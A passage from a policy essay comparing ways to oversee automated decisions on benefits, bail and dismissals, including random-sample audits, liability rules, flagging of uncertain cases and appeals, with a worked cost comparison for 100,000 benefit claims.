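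Lobel's precedent is an aviation rule that lets aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. The pilots are still in the cockpit, so they supervise the autopilot ("on the loop") instead of flying the aircraft themselves ("in the loop").

The bail study supports part of Lobel's argument, because a ban on overrides would have improved the decisions of the 90% of judges who did worse than the tool, though it would also have prevented the other 10% from improving on it. Unlike the bail decisions in the study, dismissals have no single legal goal, so a legislature would have to define a good dismissal before automating the decision.

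The main objection is that people deserve more than an accurate result. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) accepts automation in simple, low-stakes cases if people can promptly appeal to a person nearby. It argues that such cases are rare, because most official decisions require a rationale when officials make them. Generative AI can write something that resembles a rationale for refusing a claim, but the text may have little to do with why the software refused it.

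The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that people should have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cary Coglianese recounts Huq's argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), including his point that officials often give no reasons, for example when police stop someone in the street. A brief, cold interview with a powerful stranger can also be more humiliating than a refusal by a computer. These are strong objections to hurried human review but weak objections to a proper hearing. Huq also counts due process, privacy and equality as part of a better decision, so a machine would need to be more than accurate.

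A duty to automate would save reviewers' wages, but someone would have to compare the software with people again whenever the software or the claimants changed. Otherwise the duty could rest on a seller's favourable test from three years ago. In the EU, a member state might be able to impose such a duty under the national-law exception in Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Checking a sample

Under a sampling rule, the software's decisions take effect at once, and auditors later re-examine a random sample. This can expose a bad system very cheaply. In Michigan, an audit of 50 of the automated fraud findings would have turned up about 46 false ones.

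American benefit programmes have checked random samples of decisions for decades, with some discouraging results. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, staff lawyers checked a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judges about legal errors. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, compared checked and unchecked drafts across nearly 600,000 cases. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often cases came back to the board.

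The researchers concluded that the programme probably failed by design, because the board also used it to measure its own accuracy. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the board reported accuracy of 91–95%, yet nearly three-quarters of the cases that checkers had passed without error came back when veterans appealed. The checkers were clearly lenient, but veterans presumably appealed the weaker decisions, so the error rate across all approved drafts was probably lower than three-quarters. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later found that the board still hadn't fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

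Food benefits had a similar problem. States audit a random sample of households, and the federal government rechecks some of them. The USDA Office of Inspector General reported in 2015 that all eight states it visited had used consultants or committees to explain errors away instead of reporting them. States had a strong incentive to do this because low error rates could earn them bonuses and high rates could bring penalties.

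Both programmes let an organisation check its own work. The inspector general suggested that the federal government or a third party do the audits instead, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Auditors also have to look at refusals. The official error rate for food benefits leaves out people whom a state wrongly turned away, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026). Auditors can measure such mistakes, as they do in unemployment insurance. NELP's *Workers Denied* calculates from federal samples of refused unemployment claims that between 9% and 19% of refusals were improper over a ten-year period.

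Auditors can also compare outcomes across groups, such as refusal rates by town, without reopening any file. This may reveal a pattern that no single case would show. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who review only aggregate performance notice harm to individuals late.

### Liability for wrong decisions

Legislators could also make organisations pay for wrong decisions and let them work out how to prevent errors. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues for this over the EU AI Act's oversight duties, because no one can check every output of a large system and even a representative sample may miss rare harms.

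They would divide liability by the source of the problem. If the payslips in the benefits example change format and the software misreads them, the developer should pay for not updating it. If employers learn to word their forms so that the software rejects their former workers' claims, the office should pay, because it is better placed to notice. If the software kept learning from new claims, the developer and the office would share liability for this second problem.

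Liability works only if victims find out about the mistake, can prove it and think the money is worth a lawsuit. Few people will sue over three weeks of lost benefits. Without group claims or a regulator that can sue on victims' behalf, an office could treat the occasional payout as a running cost.

According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), liability for fault should depend on who actually controlled the decision, not on who signed it. The claimant would still have to prove that poor oversight caused the loss, which is particularly difficult. One way would be to show that a competent reviewer would probably have approved the claim.

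The EU had planned to make such cases easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Bauer notes that a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, helps somewhat with evidence. But Kretschmer and colleagues describe the proposal for that directive as covering damage to health, property or data, so a lost job or benefit would usually fall outside it. Insurance may be another obstacle, because insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and a small software company without cover may be unable to pay for a large mistake.

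A badly chosen penalty can also make decisions worse. A recent federal law makes states pay part of the cost of food benefits, depending on their error rates. Those rates leave out wrongful refusals, so a state could save money by refusing every doubtful claim.

### Reviewing only doubtful or contested cases

Software can send a case to a person when it is unsure of the answer. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested this on a medical system that made about 1,425 errors. The system flagged 27.7% of the cases for review, and these included about 861 of the errors but not the other 564. The study didn't test whether reviewers would correct the errors they received.

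Errors get through partly because software can give wrong answers high confidence scores. The number of flags also depends on technical choices that few outsiders would notice. Yorke applied the same rule to all eight set-ups, flagging any answer with a score below 0.99, and the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The lowest figure came from a set-up in which the model reasoned before answering, so the score may not have measured confidence in the final answer. In the benefits office, that range would mean between 900 and 41,000 reviews a year. An office could truthfully say that people review all uncertain claims even if they review very few claims.

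Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer also improves accuracy only if the reviewer is accurate enough. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental system was 92.7% accurate without review. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time on the doubtful cases raised this to 93.6%, but one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Telling reviewers that the AI has abstained can also affect their decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding unreliable predictions reduced the harm they did, but clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained missed more medical conditions.

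Review on appeal, as in Colorado, relies on the people affected to identify doubtful cases. They often have information that the software lacks, and an appeal can give them a real hearing. But most people don't appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the American health programme for older people, patients appealed only 11.5% of refused requests for treatment in 2024. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Allsup (2026), a company that represents disability claimants and so has an interest in more appeals, cites official data showing that about six in ten refused applicants don't take the first step in appealing.

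An organisation that receives few complaints may still make many mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not know how to object or may fear that objecting will count against them. An office could also reduce the number of appeals by making the form longer.

### What each method finds among 100,000 claims

Suppose the benefits office approves 70,000 claims, including 1,400 it should have refused, and refuses 30,000, including 3,000 it should have approved. That 10% error rate among refusals is near the bottom of NELP's range. Each review takes half an hour and costs $30. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions. One in five wrongly refused claimants appeals, and so does one in fifty of those rightly refused. Apart from the refusal rate, these numbers are illustrative.

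| | Review of every claim | Random 2% sample | Review on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,140 |
| Cost | $3,000,000 | $60,000 | $34,200 |
| Wrongful refusals found, out of 3,000 | 2,400 | 48 | 480 |
| Of these, suffered by people who never appeal | 1,920 | about 38 | 0 |
| Wrongful approvals found, out of 1,400 | 1,120 | about 22 | 0 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 956 | about 19 | about 5 |

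Finding an error through appeals costs only about $71, because claimants identify the cases to check. But appeals miss the 2,400 wrongly refused people who never appeal, as well as all wrongful approvals, because people don't appeal decisions in their favor.

Reviewing the sample costs about $850 per error found, the same as full review, because the claims are chosen at random. If the office corrected only the errors found in the sample, it would help 48 of the 3,000 people wrongly refused. The sample is useful mainly as evidence about the other 98,000 claims. Auditors would mark about 53 of its roughly 600 refusals as wrong, including a few that were actually correct. The office could then estimate that about 9% of all its refusals were wrong, give or take 2.3 percentage points, even if hardly anyone had complained.

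Auditors can also look for a common cause. Suppose 600 of the wrongful refusals happened because the software misread the payslips of people paid weekly. About 12 of these would be in the sample, and auditors would probably spot 10. The office could then fix the fault and decide all 600 claims again, including the 480 or so from people who hadn't appealed. The veterans' board shows that an office might not take this second step unless the law requires it.

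A 2% sample would probably miss a rare fault. If the software mishandled only 20 claims, the sample would include none of them about two times in three. Full review would catch about 16 of them but cost nearly $3 million more.

Flagging would fall between these methods. If the benefits software flagged errors as well as the orthopedic system did, the office would review 27,700 claims for $831,000 and find about 2,100 errors, including many that affect people who never appeal. That is a big assumption, because the orthopedic system was wrong far more often, so it had more errors to flag.

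### What one jurisdiction could adopt alone

Sampling and appeals are the easiest of these protections for a country to adopt without waiting for others. Sampling delays no decisions, and an appeal delays only the contested one. In the example, sampling costs 60 cents per claim and appeals cost 34 cents, compared with $30 for full review. A steelmaker required to have auditors check some of last month's bids would lose almost no speed relative to a foreign rival.

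Even 60 cents would be a burden for a company that charges $2 to process a claim. However, the precision of a large audit depends mostly on how many cases auditors examine, not on their share of the total. A company with a million decisions could also examine 2,000, which would cost 6 cents per decision. A law should therefore specify a number of cases, not a percentage. For a small employer with 500 decisions, 2% is only ten cases, too few to learn much from. Auditing the software provider, using cases from all its customers, would make more sense.

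A state can also adopt Green's approval process for its own agencies, which don't compete with foreign agencies for benefit claimants. Liability for decisions about local residents would apply to local and foreign companies alike, though some foreign companies might not pay. Selective review costs little if the software flags few cases, but a regulator would have to audit some unflagged cases to learn whether the software misses ones that need review.

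These methods do less to keep people influential inside institutions. Reviewing every claim for half an hour would take about 28 full-time caseworkers, while reviewing the 2% sample takes little more than half of one person's time. If a minister ordered the office to deny claims unlawfully, 28 caseworkers could refuse, but a part-time auditor could only report it afterwards.
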